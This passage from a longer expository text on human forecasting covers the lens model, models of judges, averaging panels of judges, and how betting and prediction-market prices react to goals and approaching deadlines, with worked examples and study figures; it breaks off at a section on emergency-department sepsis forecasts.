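| Strong outsider | 29% | 16% |

After adjusting for the pre-match odds, the minute and any red cards, Ötting and colleagues estimate that bettors staked about 40% more on a team that had just equalised than on one that had just conceded.

Bettors favoured the equalising team, but it won 27.5% of the matches, while the other team won 33.2% and the rest were drawn. Most of that gap arose because the equalising teams tended to be weaker to begin with, and after adjusting for this there was no significant difference. The bookmaker's odds showed no sign of momentum either. Betting the same amount on every equalising team would have lost about 16% of the money staked, roughly twice the loss expected from the bookmaker's margin alone.

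However, 212 matches are too few to rule out momentum. The estimated effect was slightly positive, but its 95% interval is wide. For a team that would otherwise have a 30% chance of winning, it runs from about 22% to about 46%. The test of the Cornell bets also had little power, and many researchers mistook its failure to find an effect for evidence that there was none. The football data do show that bettors weren't making money by backing every team that equalised, even if equalisers create momentum.

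The stakes are also an imperfect measure of what bettors believe, for much the same reason as the Cornell bets. A bettor who thinks an equaliser raises a team's chances by one percentage point may move the whole stake to that team. Some bettors may also be hedging an earlier bet on the other side, although Ötting and colleagues expect this to matter little.

Recent success was more closely tied to the outcome in the Cornell bets than it is after an equaliser. Cornell bettors forecast the same person's next attempt at much the same task, with nobody trying to stop it. After an equaliser, which came in the 47th minute on average, the result depends on both teams over the rest of the match, and the team that conceded can change how it plays. One goal is also weaker evidence of better-than-usual play than a run of shots.

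The Cornell bettors also had an easier standard to meet. Their bets counted as informative if players made more shots when the bet was on a hit. A football bettor has to beat odds that already allow for the strength of the teams, the score and the time left, and do so by enough to cover the bookmaker's margin. Even a bettor who correctly detected momentum would lose money if the odds already allowed for it.

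## How judges weigh cues, and what averaging many judges adds

A run of made shots helps a little in predicting the next one, but most fans seem to give it too much weight. Most forecasts draw on several cues, which gives judges more ways to go wrong. They can rely on a cue that matters little, overlook one that matters a lot, or weigh the cues sensibly on average but inconsistently from case to case. Replacing a judge with a formula that imitates them and averaging several judges are both fairly simple ways to reduce this inconsistency. Neither does much to correct a mistaken idea that all the judges share.

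### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik pictured a judge as seeing the outcome through a lens made of cues. The Brunswik Society's (2025) primer on the modern version of this lens model places the cues between the outcome and the judge. Researchers then examine how closely each cue is related to the outcome and to the judgement.

The college teachers in Ambady and Rosenthal's study make a handy example, because two assistants also counted specific behaviours in the silent clips.

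| Behaviour | Correlation with strangers' ratings | Correlation with students' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Nodding | .37 | .38 |
| Frowning | −.61 | −.46 |
| Fidgeting with the hands | −.39 | −.70 |
| Leaning forward | .02 | −.49 |

The strangers' ratings tracked nodding about as closely as the students' ratings did. The strangers seem to have given too much weight to frowning and too little to fidgeting, and leaning forward did not affect their ratings. With only 13 teachers, though, any of these differences could be due to chance.

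Taking one cue at a time also ignores the overlap between cues. A teacher who fidgets may frown too. Researchers therefore usually fit two formulas to the same cases, each a weighted sum of the cues. One comes as close as possible to the outcomes and the other as close as possible to the judge's forecasts. The lens model equation, which dates from 1964, connects the two formulas to the judge's accuracy:

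r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

- r_a is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between forecasts and outcomes.
- R_e is the predictability of the outcome, the correlation between the outcomes and the formula fitted to them.
- R_s is the judge's consistency, the correlation between the forecasts and the formula fitted to them.
- G is the match between the two formulas, the correlation between their predictions. It is 1 if the judge gives the cues the same relative weights as the outcome does.
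- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is above zero if the judge knows something valid that a weighted sum of the recorded cues misses, such as a patient's grey colour that nobody wrote down.

"Consistency" is a slightly misleading name for R_s. A judge who always follows the same rule will still score below 1 if the rule is not a weighted sum, for example if fever counts only in patients over 70.

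### Replacing a judge with a model of the judge

Suppose a triage nurse forecasts admissions with R_e = .7, R_s = .8, G = .9 and C = 0. The nurse's accuracy is then .9 × .7 × .8, or about .50.

The formula fitted to the nurse's forecasts uses the nurse's own weights but applies them identically to every patient, so R_s becomes 1 and accuracy rises to .9 × .7 = .63. The formula forecasts better than the nurse even though it was fitted only to the nurse's forecasts, with no data on which patients the hospital admitted. Psychologists call this bootstrapping (statisticians use the same word for something unrelated).

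The formula benefits from leaving out the nurse's lapses, but it also leaves out anything the nurse knows beyond the recorded cues. The nurse predicts better than the formula only if that knowledge adds more than the .126 (.63 − .504) lost to lapses. The two square roots are .714 and .6, and their product is .428, so C must exceed .126/.428, or about .29.

That threshold depends on the nurse and the task. If the nurse's consistency were .95 instead of .8, a C of about .14 would be enough, because the formula would have fewer lapses to remove. If the recorded cues predicted the outcome better, the threshold would rise, because less would remain for the nurse's extra knowledge to explain.

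### Results from 259 tasks

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collects lens model figures from 78 works published between 1954 and 2006, covering 259 judgement tasks and almost 320,000 judgements. (The 2008 journal version covers 249 tasks.) Many of the tasks were laboratory exercises with two or three cues, but the collection also includes forecasts of violence by new prison inmates and the hail forecasts described below.

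Judges' accuracy averaged .55, with a G of .81, an R_e of .79, an R_s of .80 and a C of .05. The models of the judges averaged .64. With the other values at these averages, C would have to be about .35, far above the observed average of .05, for judges to be as accurate as their models.

The averages hide large differences between kinds of task and judge.

| Tasks | Judge's accuracy | Model of the judge | Model's lead | C |
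|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cues | .63 | .71 | .08 | .07 |
| Three cues | .55 | .69 | .13 | .00 |
| More than three cues | .51 | .55 | .07 | .08 |
| Laboratory | .56 | .66 | .10 | .04 |
| Field | .52 | .57 | .06 | .09 |
| Novices | .56 | .67 | .11 | .03 |
| Experts | .49 | .51 | .01 | .17 |

(The lead doesn't always equal the difference between the two columns, because some studies lacked a figure.)

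Experts were nearly as accurate as their models. Their C of .17 was the highest in the table, and with their other averages they would have needed about .23 to equal their models' accuracy, so the equation explains fairly well why they came close. Experts seem to know things that a weighted sum of the recorded cues leaves out. They were still no more accurate than novices, though their tasks were also less predictable. After Karelaia and Hogarth adjusted for the task, experts were more consistent than novices but did not match the weights better or forecast more accurately.

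Judges weighted cues less well when there were more of them. G averaged .88 in tasks with two or three cues and .71 in tasks with more. Accuracy was highest (.66) when every cue deserved the same weight, and lowest (.51) when each cue outweighed all the less important ones combined. One explanation is that people start a new task expecting to weight the cues about equally, and are slow to give one cue the dominant weight it deserves.

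In studies with repeated trials, judges' accuracy rose by .18 on average with practice. After adjusting for their starting level and the type of task, Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that judges learned more when told the outcome of each case, which is the kind of feedback a spectator gets from seeing every shot land. Telling judges how the cues relate to the outcome did seem to help them weight the cues better and judge more consistently.

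For forecasts from observation, I think the most interesting comparison is a less prominent one.

In tasks with more than three cues, judges who had to pick out the cues themselves had an average accuracy of .62, against .46 for judges who were given the values. The first group weighted the cues more accurately (.80 against .67) but applied their weights less consistently (.75 against .83). This is encouraging for nurses who look at the patient as well as the chart, but it isn't a controlled comparison, because the 27 tasks of one kind differed in other ways from the 67 of the other.

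The figures are probably biased toward the models in two ways. Many laboratory studies gave no value for C, and Karelaia and Hogarth set it to zero, which assumes that the judges had no useful knowledge beyond what their models captured. They also note that a judge's model should be tested on new cases, but most of their figures come from the cases used to fit it. Measurement error, by contrast, makes the models' advantage look smaller. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* corrected for it, which earlier meta-analyses had not done properly, and found a larger advantage across 31 studies with 1,151 judges.

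### Forecasting hail from radar

Hail forecasters work with short horizons because a storm on a radar screen produces hail soon, if at all. In a 1989 experiment, Stewart, Moninger and colleagues compared seven meteorologists with models of their own judgments. Hammond and Lusk (1991) reprint the study in *Effects of Stress on Judgment and Decision Making In Dynamic Tasks*, alongside their own work on storms.

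To make sure that all the meteorologists had the same information, the researchers gave them six features of each storm rather than radar images to interpret. These features included the strength of the radar echo at low and middle levels, the storm's tilt and its rotation. The meteorologists then stated the probability of any hail and of severe hail for 75 radar scans, 25 of which they saw twice.

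The table gives the results for any hail. The last column is the scaled Brier score, the improvement over always forecasting the base rate.

| Meteorologist | Correlation with hail | Correlation for the model of that meteorologist | Meteorologist's scaled Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | .48 | .41 | 5% |
| E | .47 | .45 | 8% |
| D | .45 | .43 | −88% |
| B | .43 | .42 | −34% |
| C | .42 | .45 | 6% |
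| G | .39 | .43 | −70% |
| F | .35 | .37 | −102% |

All seven meteorologists could tell hailstorms from other storms to some extent, but four had worse Brier scores than someone who gave the base rate every time. Meteorologist D had the third-best correlation but a Brier score nearly twice as bad as the base rate's. The bad scores came from poor calibration, mainly an average forecast probability far from the rate at which hail occurred. For severe hail, only Meteorologist A beat the base rate, by 9%.

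If a judge's forecasts are too high or too low on average, a model of the judge will be off by the same amount, because its average forecast is the same as the judge's. The lens model equation doesn't reflect this error either, because it measures accuracy as a correlation, which doesn't change when every forecast is shifted by the same amount.

Even by correlation, the models did no better than the meteorologists here, averaging .42 against .43. For severe hail the models were slightly ahead, at .36 against .35. The models had little inconsistency to remove, because the meteorologists mostly gave similar forecasts when they saw the same scan again (correlations of .89 to .95 for any hail). The exception was meteorologist E's severe-hail forecasts, at .69, and much of the inconsistency came from one storm to which E gave 10% the first time and 50% the second.

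Only forecaster A clearly beat their model, for both kinds of hail, while the weakest forecasters did slightly worse than theirs. Perhaps A knew something that a weighted sum could not express. But luck would produce the same pattern, since a lucky forecaster looks better than a model of their usual habits and an unlucky one looks worse. Stewart, Moninger and colleagues did not settle which explanation was right.

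### Simple formulas and complicated explanations

Weighted sums (with curves allowed for echo strength and rotation) accounted for 80% to 92% of the variation in the meteorologists' forecasts, although all of them said that they combined the features in ways a simple sum could not capture. HAIL, an expert system that combined the features through more complicated rules, reproduced the forecasts less well, even those of the meteorologist who had written its rules. It still forecast severe hail fairly well, with a correlation of .41 that only meteorologist A exceeded.

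A weighted sum can give nearly the same results as many other rules when the cues tend to point the same way, as they did here, so this does not prove that the meteorologists were adding up cues in their heads. For the same reason, people who weight the cues differently can make similar forecasts. In forecasting any hail, E put 47% of the total weight on the mid-level echo, while F put 14% on it and relied most on rotation, but their forecasts correlated at .77.

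Across all pairs of meteorologists, the median correlation between forecasts was .86 for both kinds of hail. Stewart, Moninger and colleagues describe some of this as false agreement, because the forecasters agreed on the answer without agreeing on how to reach it. Their differences appear when some features suggest hail and others don't, which is when a second opinion would be most useful. The forecasts also correlated about twice as strongly with each other as with actual hail, so the agreement is little evidence that they were right.

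### More information about a storm

Hammond and Lusk also report studies of microbursts, sudden downdrafts that can crash low-flying aircraft. In one, forecasters received exact values for the warning signs and estimated the probability of a microburst. A weighted sum again described their forecasts adequately, but the forecasters agreed only modestly with one another. In another, they watched storms develop under conditions like those of their normal work and had to judge the warning signs for themselves. They agreed even less about the chance of a microburst, and hardly at all about the sign they considered most important.

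These experts had worked together for years. They saw much the same things in the basic radar data but drew different conclusions from them.

As a storm developed and more information came in, there was some sign that the forecasters agreed more, and half of them gave more extreme probabilities. Neither change is evidence of greater accuracy. More extreme forecasts earn a better Brier score only if they are extreme about the right storms, and forecasters can agree on a wrong reading as easily as on a correct one. Stewart, Moninger and colleagues also expected extra information to make forecasters less consistent, as people generally are when a task gets more complicated.

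### What averaging removes

Averaging several judges' forecasts reduces inconsistency without requiring a formula or a list of cues. Suppose nine nurses have the values used earlier (R_e of .7, R_s of .8, G of .9 and C of 0), use the same weights and have unrelated lapses. Each nurse alone has an accuracy of .50. When their forecasts are averaged, the lapses mostly cancel, raising consistency to .97 and accuracy to .61. With more nurses, accuracy would approach .63, the same as that of the model of a single nurse.

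Real judges also weight cues differently, which gives averaging an advantage over the model. If one nurse gives age too much weight and another too little, their average is closer to the right weight, whereas a formula fitted to the first nurse repeats the mistake. Averaging also keeps any valid knowledge that the nurses share but that isn't in the record.

Averaging judges' ratings also keeps the mistakes they share. In the made-up example of strangers rating teachers, 20% of the variation in ratings came from teaching skill, 50% from a shared liking for lively people and 30% from each rater's quirks. Averaging nine raters cuts the variation from quirks to a ninth but doesn't reduce the variation from the shared liking. The correlation with skill rises only from .45 to .52, and it could not exceed .53 with any number of raters. The reliability of the ratings rises from .70 to .95, so anyone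 who looked only at reliability would greatly overestimate the panel's accuracy.

The judges who agreed about which teachers raised test scores, but did no better than chance, were probably in this position. Adding more judges of the same kind would have made their average judgment more stable without making it more accurate.

### One judge from a panel of nine

The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of *n* judges, where *r* is the reliability of one judge, or roughly the correlation between any two:

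reliability of the average = n·r / [1 + (n − 1)·r]

A related formula gives the average's accuracy:

accuracy of the average = accuracy of one judge × √(n / [1 + (n − 1)·r])

Both formulas treat the judges as interchangeable. The second can be used to estimate how accurate one judge was in Ambady and Rosenthal's college study, where the pooled ratings of nine strangers correlated at .76 with the students' ratings. One stranger's overall rating had a reliability of .36, so pooling nine strangers multiplied accuracy by √(9/(1 + 8 × .36)), or 1.52. A typical single stranger's ratings would therefore have correlated at .76/1.52, or .50, with the students' ratings.

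The published reliability of all nine judges together was .85, slightly more than the .84 that the formula gives. Using .85 and .36 gives .76 × √(.36/.85), or .49, and working back from .85 alone gives .51. So one person watching half a minute of silent video managed a correlation of about .5, which accounts for a quarter of the variation in the students' ratings, while the pooled figure accounts for well over half. A correlation of .5 is still impressive for half a minute, but people usually take a different claim away from the study.

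The correlations for the other panels shrink similarly. The high-school panel's correlation of .68 with the principal's ratings implies about .44 for one judge, and the .71 from six seconds of college video implies about .42. All of these estimates are very uncertain because there were so few teachers. For the single college judge, the 95% interval on the pooled correlation translates into a range of about .24 to .60, even if the reliabilities are exactly right.

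How much a panel adds depends on how much its members disagree. The table applies the same formula to the strangers and to the hail forecasters, whose forecasts typically correlated .86 with one another.

| Number of judges averaged | Strangers rating college teachers | Meteorologists forecasting any hail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .50 | .43 |
| 2 | .61 | .44 |
| 5 | .71 | .45 |
| 9 | .76 | .46 |
| Unlimited | .83 | .46 |

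Adding a second stranger helps more than adding any number of meteorologists would. The meteorologists had little random error to cancel, and because they all worked from the same six features, they all lacked any information those features left out. An average of the seven would have fallen slightly short of A's .48, but nobody could have known beforehand that A would do best, and averaging avoids the risk of picking F.

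The number of judges needed also depends on what they are rating. A single stranger's rating of how enthusiastic a teacher seemed had a reliability of .46, compared with .15 for honesty. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging the ratings of five strangers would bring reliability to .8 for enthusiasm, while honesty would take 23.

Averaging judgments that differ improves accuracy only if the judges know something relevant, rather than all guessing. Pooling helped with the silent election clips and with telling friends from strangers.

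Averaging does not remove errors that judges share, so adding a different kind of forecast can improve accuracy more than adding another similar judge. *The Accuracy of Combining Judgemental and Statistical Forecasts* tested this on 68 monthly data series, averaging people's forecasts with one another or with those of a simple statistical method. The combinations were more accurate than single forecasts, especially at short horizons and on the easier series. Calculating the average also worked far better than letting people combine the forecasts by judgement, which reintroduces inconsistency.

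## Revising forecasts while an event unfolds

Betting markets also combine many people's forecasts. In-play markets do so continuously, leaving a record of each change in the forecast that researchers can check against the result. After a goal in football, prices usually move to about the right level as soon as betting resumes. But they do not move before the goal, and on some subjects they stay too close to 50%, or too far from it, almost to the end.

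### From odds to probabilities

Decimal odds are the total payout on a stake of 1. A £10 bet at odds of 2.00 returns £20 if it wins, so a bettor has to win half of such bets to break even. The implied probability is therefore 1 divided by the odds. A bookmaker's implied probabilities add up to more than 100% because the odds include a profit margin. For example, odds of 2.00 on a home win, 3.40 on a draw and 3.80 on an away win imply 50.0%, 29.4% and 26.3%, or 105.7% in total.

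Winkelmann and Deutscher (2025), in *Do Betting Markets Sense a Goal Coming?*, remove the margin in the usual way, by dividing each figure by the total:

probability of a home win = (1/O_home) / (1/O_home + 1/O_draw + 1/O_away)

That gives 47.3%, 27.8% and 24.9%. The formula assumes that the bookmaker spreads the margin proportionally across the three results, which may not be quite true.

On a betting exchange, customers bet against each other and the exchange takes a commission on winnings, so its prices contain almost no margin. In one Premier League match on Betfair, the largest exchange, the implied probabilities added up to less than 101% nearly throughout (Angelini, De Angelis and Singleton, 2022, *Informational efficiency and behaviour within in-play prediction markets*).

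In-play prices reflect more than what people can foresee by watching. Bookmakers often base their odds on statistical models. On exchanges, casual fans bet against professionals who use quantitative methods, and bookmakers bet there too. Large bets also move the price more than small ones, whoever places them. An accurate price could therefore come from observant spectators, good statistical models or both.

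### What happens to the price after a goal

A forecast made during an event should keep changing as time passes, even when nothing happens. Borussia Dortmund began one match against Stuttgart with a 74.7% chance of winning, according to the odds that Winkelmann and Deutscher analysed. By the time Dortmund scored in the 62nd minute, that chance had fallen to 57.4%, because every goalless minute made a draw more likely. Such changes make it hard to test how people react to a goal. If the odds drift afterwards, bettors may still be reacting to the goal, or they may just be allowing for the time that has passed.

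In *Information and Efficiency*, Reade and Croxson (2013) studied goals scored just before half-time. Nobody plays during the break, so a price that has fully adjusted to the goal should stay the same until the restart. They found that prices adjusted swiftly and fully. However, the sample was small, with 53 matches according to Gauriot and Page (2020) in *How Market Prices React to Information*. The test also cannot detect errors that persist through the break. If bettors all overrated a goal by five percentage points and kept that view, the price would stay the same and pass the test.

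Gauriot and Page compared shots that went in off the post with shots that hit the post and stayed out. Whether such a shot goes in is largely luck, so the near misses show how the price would have moved without a goal. They collected 5,176 such shots from 7,703 matches in five leading European leagues, and 970 of them went in. For shots from the same part of the pitch, the players and teams involved did not differ significantly between the goals and the near misses.

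After each shot, the researchers recorded the first exchange price on the shooting team to win and subtracted it from the result, coded 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. They then compared these errors for goals and for near misses from almost the same spot (54 centimetres apart on average). The errors differed by 1.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.5 to 3.1, so the first bets after a goal put the team's chances about right on average. Betfair helps a little by suspending betting until the goal is certain, usually for a few seconds, which gives bettors time to think.

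The exception was a goal in the last 15 minutes that turned a draw into a lead. The price after such a goal was about 17 points too low relative to the near misses. This estimate comes from only 296 shots and was the largest of 132 that Gauriot and Page tested, but it remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Most of the gap closed quickly, although some remained five minutes later. In the journal version, Gauriot and Page (2026) describe the under-reaction to large news as short-lived.

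They suspect that bettors run short of money rather than misjudge the goal. If a contract pays £1 when a team wins, £100 buys 1,000 contracts at 10p each but only 125 at 80p. A late goal can push the correct price from near zero to near £1, so bettors who see that the price is too low can do less to correct it. Late goals that broke a tie also led to about £86,000 of trading on average, compared with about £17,000 for a typical goal. If this explanation is right, many bettors may have forecast correctly even though the market price was wrong.

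### Surprising goals

Angelini and colleagues looked at the first goal in 882 Premier League matches, using betting exchange prices recorded every ten seconds. They tested whether information known at the time, such as the minute of the goal or the team's chances before kick-off, could predict the price's error. If prices reflect all the available information, their errors should not be predictable from it.

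Prices passed the test for the team that had conceded but not for the team that had scored. The table applies the published equations for home teams to four made-up cases. A positive figure means the team won more often than its price implied. The coefficients are rounded, so the figures for late goals could be off by about three points.

| Home team that scores first | Error 20 seconds later | Error five minutes later |
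|---|---|---|
| Outsider (20% before kick-off), 10th minute | +1 point | −2 points |
| Outsider, 75th minute | +14 points | +11 points |
| Favourite (70% before kick-off), 10th minute | −8 points | −8 points |
| Favourite, 75th minute | +5 points | +5 points |

Bettors seem to have overreacted to early goals by favourites, which confirmed their expectations, and underreacted to late goals by outsiders. Bets placed 20 seconds after a goal on every scoring team that was underpriced according to the equations would have returned 35% for home teams and 70% for away teams, before commission. Bets placed after five minutes would have returned 12% and 25%. These figures overstate what bettors could expect, because Angelini and colleagues used the same matches to find the underpriced teams and to test the bets.

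Earlier findings differ on how surprise affects bettors' reactions. Choi and Hui, cited by Angelini and colleagues, found that bettors usually under-react to goals but over-react to very surprising ones. Gauriot and Page point out that such studies rely on price drift after a goal, which is hard to interpret while the match clock is running.

### Why the goal studies disagree

The three studies measured different things. Reade and Croxson tested whether the price stopped moving. Angelini and colleagues tested whether the price was right, so their measure includes any bias that existed before the goal. Gauriot and Page subtracted the error after near misses, which removes most of that earlier bias, to isolate the error that the goal caused. Without this step, their data also showed significant under-reaction in several situations, but most of it disappeared when they subtracted the near-miss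 error.

In the Premier League sample, prices were already biased before kick-off, with outsiders winning more often than their prices implied. Angelini and colleagues checked this on a later season, 2019–20, by backing every team whose price was in the range they had found to be too low. About 31 of the 175 bets won, compared with about 17 implied by the prices, a difference unlikely to be due to luck. Yet Gauriot and Page, with far more matches from the same exchange, found that outsiders were slightly overpriced, with no error larger than about one point. The results may differ because of the league or because of mixing pre-match and in-play prices, but neither study establishes the reason.

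The two studies agree more closely on late goals than their main findings suggest. The first goal of a match always breaks a tie, so a late first goal by an outsider is one of the situations in which Gauriot and Page also found prices too low. Goals scored around half-time come too early in the match to show this underpricing.

A goal is also among the easiest news to react to, since everyone sees it and knows which team it helps. Other news takes longer to reach the odds. Fischer and Schmal (2025), in *Pricing in response to new information*, found that after announcements that elite footballers would miss a match, the odds of 32 bookmakers barely moved at first and adjusted late. Even clear news can overload people who have several prices to watch. Brown, in *Information Processing Constraints and Asset Mispricing*, found that prices for two equivalent bets temporarily diverged during Wimbledon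 tennis matches, partly because traders updated one more often than the other.

More time and information do not always improve a forecast. In *Inefficient Forecasts at the Sportsbook*, Simon (2024) tracked four bookmakers' odds on 3,681 Major League Baseball games, from when betting opened until it closed. The forecasts implied by the odds were mostly reliable, but for weekend day games, those at the start of play were significantly worse than those from 90 minutes earlier. One possible reason is that casual bettors move the odds just before these games. All the odds were set before the first pitch, so they show how forecasts change as a game approaches but not how people react to play.

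### Seeing a goal coming

Bettors can react accurately to goals without being able to predict them. Winkelmann and Deutscher tested for foresight using a large bookmaker's records from the 2018–19 Bundesliga season. They checked whether the odds or the bets shifted towards the scoring team just before the first goal, in the 256 matches where that goal came in the sixth minute or later.

Their model of the odds accounted for each team's chances of winning before kick-off, the time played, red cards and expected goals (a running total of the goals a team's scoring chances would normally produce). They then added a variable equal to 1 divided by the number of minutes until the goal. It is 0.1 ten minutes before the goal, 0.5 two minutes before and 1 in the last minute, so it captures any movement in the odds that grows as the goal approaches.

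The bookmaker's odds showed no such movement. In the last minute, the scoring team's implied chance of winning was 0.5 points lower than otherwise expected, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to +0.2 points. The odds did respond to events that had already happened. A red card lowered a team's implied chance of winning by about 12 points, and a red card for the opponent raised it by about 17.

In one of the matches that Angelini and colleagues studied, Southampton's opening goal raised the team's implied chance of winning from 35% to 62%. A team that averages 1.5 goals a match has about a 1.7% chance of scoring in any given minute. If a bookmaker noticed that this chance had doubled, they should raise the team's chance of winning by roughly 1.7% of those 27 points, or nearly half a point. Even this small rise is above the top of the interval, so the bookmaker probably was not adjusting the odds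 by this much in the typical minute before a goal.

The evidence on bettors is less precise. On average, 58% of the money staked on the two teams went on the one that would score first, but bettors tend to back strong and popular teams, and strong teams score first more often. After Winkelmann and Deutscher adjusted for this, the scoring team's share of the stakes was only about two points higher in the last minute before the goal, with an interval from roughly −1 to +5 points. Bettors had some idea which team would score, but the study did not detect any ability to anticipate when.

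The raw data recorded bets every second, but they were so erratic that Winkelmann and Deutscher pooled them into one-minute intervals. If bettors reacted to a dangerous attack five seconds before the goal, pooling would hide most of that reaction. The study therefore tests foresight over minutes, during which a goal depends on many passes and tackles that have not happened yet. It doesn't conflict with the evidence that skilled athletes can read a movement a fraction of a second before the ball leaves the hand. Bettors who rush to back a team that has just equalised may simply be treating the last goal as a sign of the next one.

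### Calibration as the end approaches

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) uses data from Kalshi and Polymarket, two exchanges where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. The events include elections, sports results and the next day's temperature. The paper examines whether a price of 70 cents means a 70% chance, which is a separate question from whether the price adjusts to news.

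Le's method, logistic recalibration, finds the curve that best turns prices into the frequencies with which events occurred:

logit(*p\**) = *a* + *b* × logit(*p*), where logit(*p*) = ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)]

Here *p* is the price and *p\** is the corrected probability. The logit is 0 at 50% and grows without limit towards 100%. The intercept *a* corrects prices that are too high or too low overall, and the slope *b* stretches or shrinks their distance from 50%. If *a* is near zero, prices are well calibrated when *b* is 1, too close to 50% when *b* is above 1, and too far from 50% when *b* is below 1.

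For political contracts a few days before the result, the slope is 1.83. A price of 70 cents has a logit of 0.85, and multiplying that by 1.83 gives 1.55, or a probability of about 83%. For weather contracts in their last hour, the slope is 0.69, so the same price corresponds to a probability of about 64%. Both examples assume an intercept of zero.

These are some of the slopes on Kalshi, by time left until the contract closed:

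| Subject | Under 1 hour | 1–3 hours | 6–12 hours | 24–48 hours | 2–7 days | Over a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 0.93 | 1.55 | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 0.96 | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.04 | 1.74 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 1.07 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 1.02 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 1.07 | 0.96 |

Sports prices were close to calibrated throughout the last 48 hours, with slopes from 0.90 to 1.10, and became too cautious only at long horizons. Political prices were too cautious at almost every horizon. Their slope dipped to 0.93 at one to three hours, which seems to reflect an unusual mix of contracts, since 63% of the trades in that period concerned the Trump administration. Weather prices were too extreme in the last two days, most of all in the last hour.

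A check that assumed no particular curve gave similar results. Contracts priced at 75 cents paid out about 89% of the time in politics and 69% in weather. Political prices were also too close to 50 cents on Polymarket, with an average slope of 1.45, though trade times there are too imprecise for the last three hours to be usable.

The individual slopes are less reliable than the number of trades would imply. Le analysed 58.7 million Kalshi trades, but thousands of them can concern one election, and those are all right or wrong together. Allowing for this made the standard errors about 50 times larger, and roughly half of the variation in slopes across subjects, horizons and trade sizes turned out to be noise. A difference of 0.1 between two cells in the table is therefore probably not meaningful. The underconfidence in political prices remained after the correction.

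Despite their poor calibration, political prices had the best Brier score of the six subjects Le examined, at 0.119. Sports prices were far better calibrated but scored 0.185. Political prices separated events that happened from those that did not much more sharply (a resolution of 0.147, against 0.063 for sports), which outweighed their miscalibration penalty of 0.024. Adjusting political prices away from 50% could improve their calibration while keeping this sharper separation, if the pattern lasts.

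### Caution or the cost of waiting

Le suggests that prices in political markets are cautious because traders with strong opposing convictions keep pushing them back towards the middle, and that weather traders over-react to the latest forecast. The data do not allow a direct test of either idea.

A market price can also look cautious when nobody has made a forecasting error. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, give the example of a Polymarket contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025, where the "no" side cost about 96 cents for months. Buying "no" meant locking money away for most of a year to earn about 4%, which many traders could earn elsewhere, so the price did not necessarily mean they saw a 4% chance of the Second Coming.

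Near-certain contracts generally trade further below $1 the longer traders must wait to be paid. Gebele and Matthes estimate that adjusting for the cost of waiting removes 48% to 88% of this pattern. Some of what looks like traders' caution in long-horizon prices is therefore probably compensation for having their money tied up.

The cost of waiting for a payout cannot explain much of the caution in political prices close to the result. If a contract has an 83% chance of paying $1 within a week and costs 70 cents, a trader can expect a return of about 18% in that week, far more than ordinary interest would pay. Kalshi also pays interest on the money traders have tied up, which reduces the cost of waiting.

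### One person forecasting how long something will last

People in a football market know roughly when the match will end, but in many other situations they have to forecast the timing itself, such as when a meeting will finish or an epidemic will peak. The psychologists Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed a Bayesian account of how people make these forecasts. Orr (2025) explains and tests it in *On Optimality and Human Prediction of Event Duration in Real-Time, Real-World Contexts*.

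A person starts with a prior, a belief about how long such events usually last, and updates it with the time that has passed:

P(total | elapsed) ∝ P(elapsed | total) × P(total)

The first term on the right is 1 divided by the total duration if that duration is longer than the elapsed time, and zero if it is shorter. It takes this form because someone who comes across an event at a random moment is equally likely to arrive at any point in it.

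With a fixed prior, the predicted length of an event increases as the event goes on. Suppose meetings last 30, 40 or 60 minutes equally often, and someone looks in after 20 minutes. The three durations get weights of 1/30, 1/40 and 1/60, or 44%, 33% and 22% after rescaling, so the expected length is 40 minutes. After 35 minutes, the shortest duration is ruled out and the expected length rises to 48 minutes. After 45 minutes, the only possible length is 60 minutes.

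Griffiths and Tenenbaum found that people's single forecasts, such as how long a 55-year-old will live, match this model well. Repeated forecasts of one event are harder to explain with it. Orr imagines a train passenger who says throughout the journey that it will take 50 minutes. To produce that answer after 41 minutes, the model needs a prior with a median of 50 minutes. After 47 minutes it needs a median of 44, and after 49 minutes it needs 32. Orr calls this drop the "prior crash". One minute from the station, the passenger would have to believe that such journeys normally take about half an hour. A far more natural explanation is that the passenger has looked out of the window and recognised the approach to the station.

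The 1/total term is also doubtful here. It suits someone who starts observing at a random moment, but a passenger who has been aboard since departure can only rule out journeys shorter than the time already elapsed, and has no reason to favour the shorter of those that remain.

Orr studied 401 forecasts by 39 members of Metaculus, a public forecasting website. Between late 2021 and mid-January 2022, they forecast when the Omicron wave of COVID-19 would peak. They could revise their answers as often as they liked, and the site gave them a link to daily case counts. Orr dated the start of the wave to 29 November 2021, took the middle of each person's stated range as the forecast, and calculated the prior that the Bayesian model would need to produce it.

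Orr provisionally concludes that the model is incomplete. It doesn't handle repeated forecasts of the same event well, and it can't use information that arrives along the way. The second criticism is hard to dispute, because a model whose only evidence is the time elapsed will forecast a later and later peak, whether cases are rising quickly or have begun to level off.

The data are less informative about how people revise. Orr calculated the priors from the forecasts by assuming that the model was right and that every prior followed a Poisson distribution, so they don't measure what anyone believed. No one recorded whether forecasters had looked at the case counts before changing an answer. Half the group made three forecasts or fewer, so the other half supplied at least 85% of the total. Whether such frequent revisers are also more accurate is a separate question. All 39 people were forecasting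 the same Omicron wave, which makes it hard to tell a general habit of revision from a response to how that wave spread.

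## Doctors' and nurses' first impressions compared with scores and machine learning

Emergency departments are a good place to compare people with models because both can make a forecast for the same patient at about the same time. In one large recent comparison, physicians identified patients with sepsis better than standard scores and a small statistical model did, but in another, a much larger model forecast hospital admission better than triage nurses did.

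### Fifteen minutes to recognise sepsis

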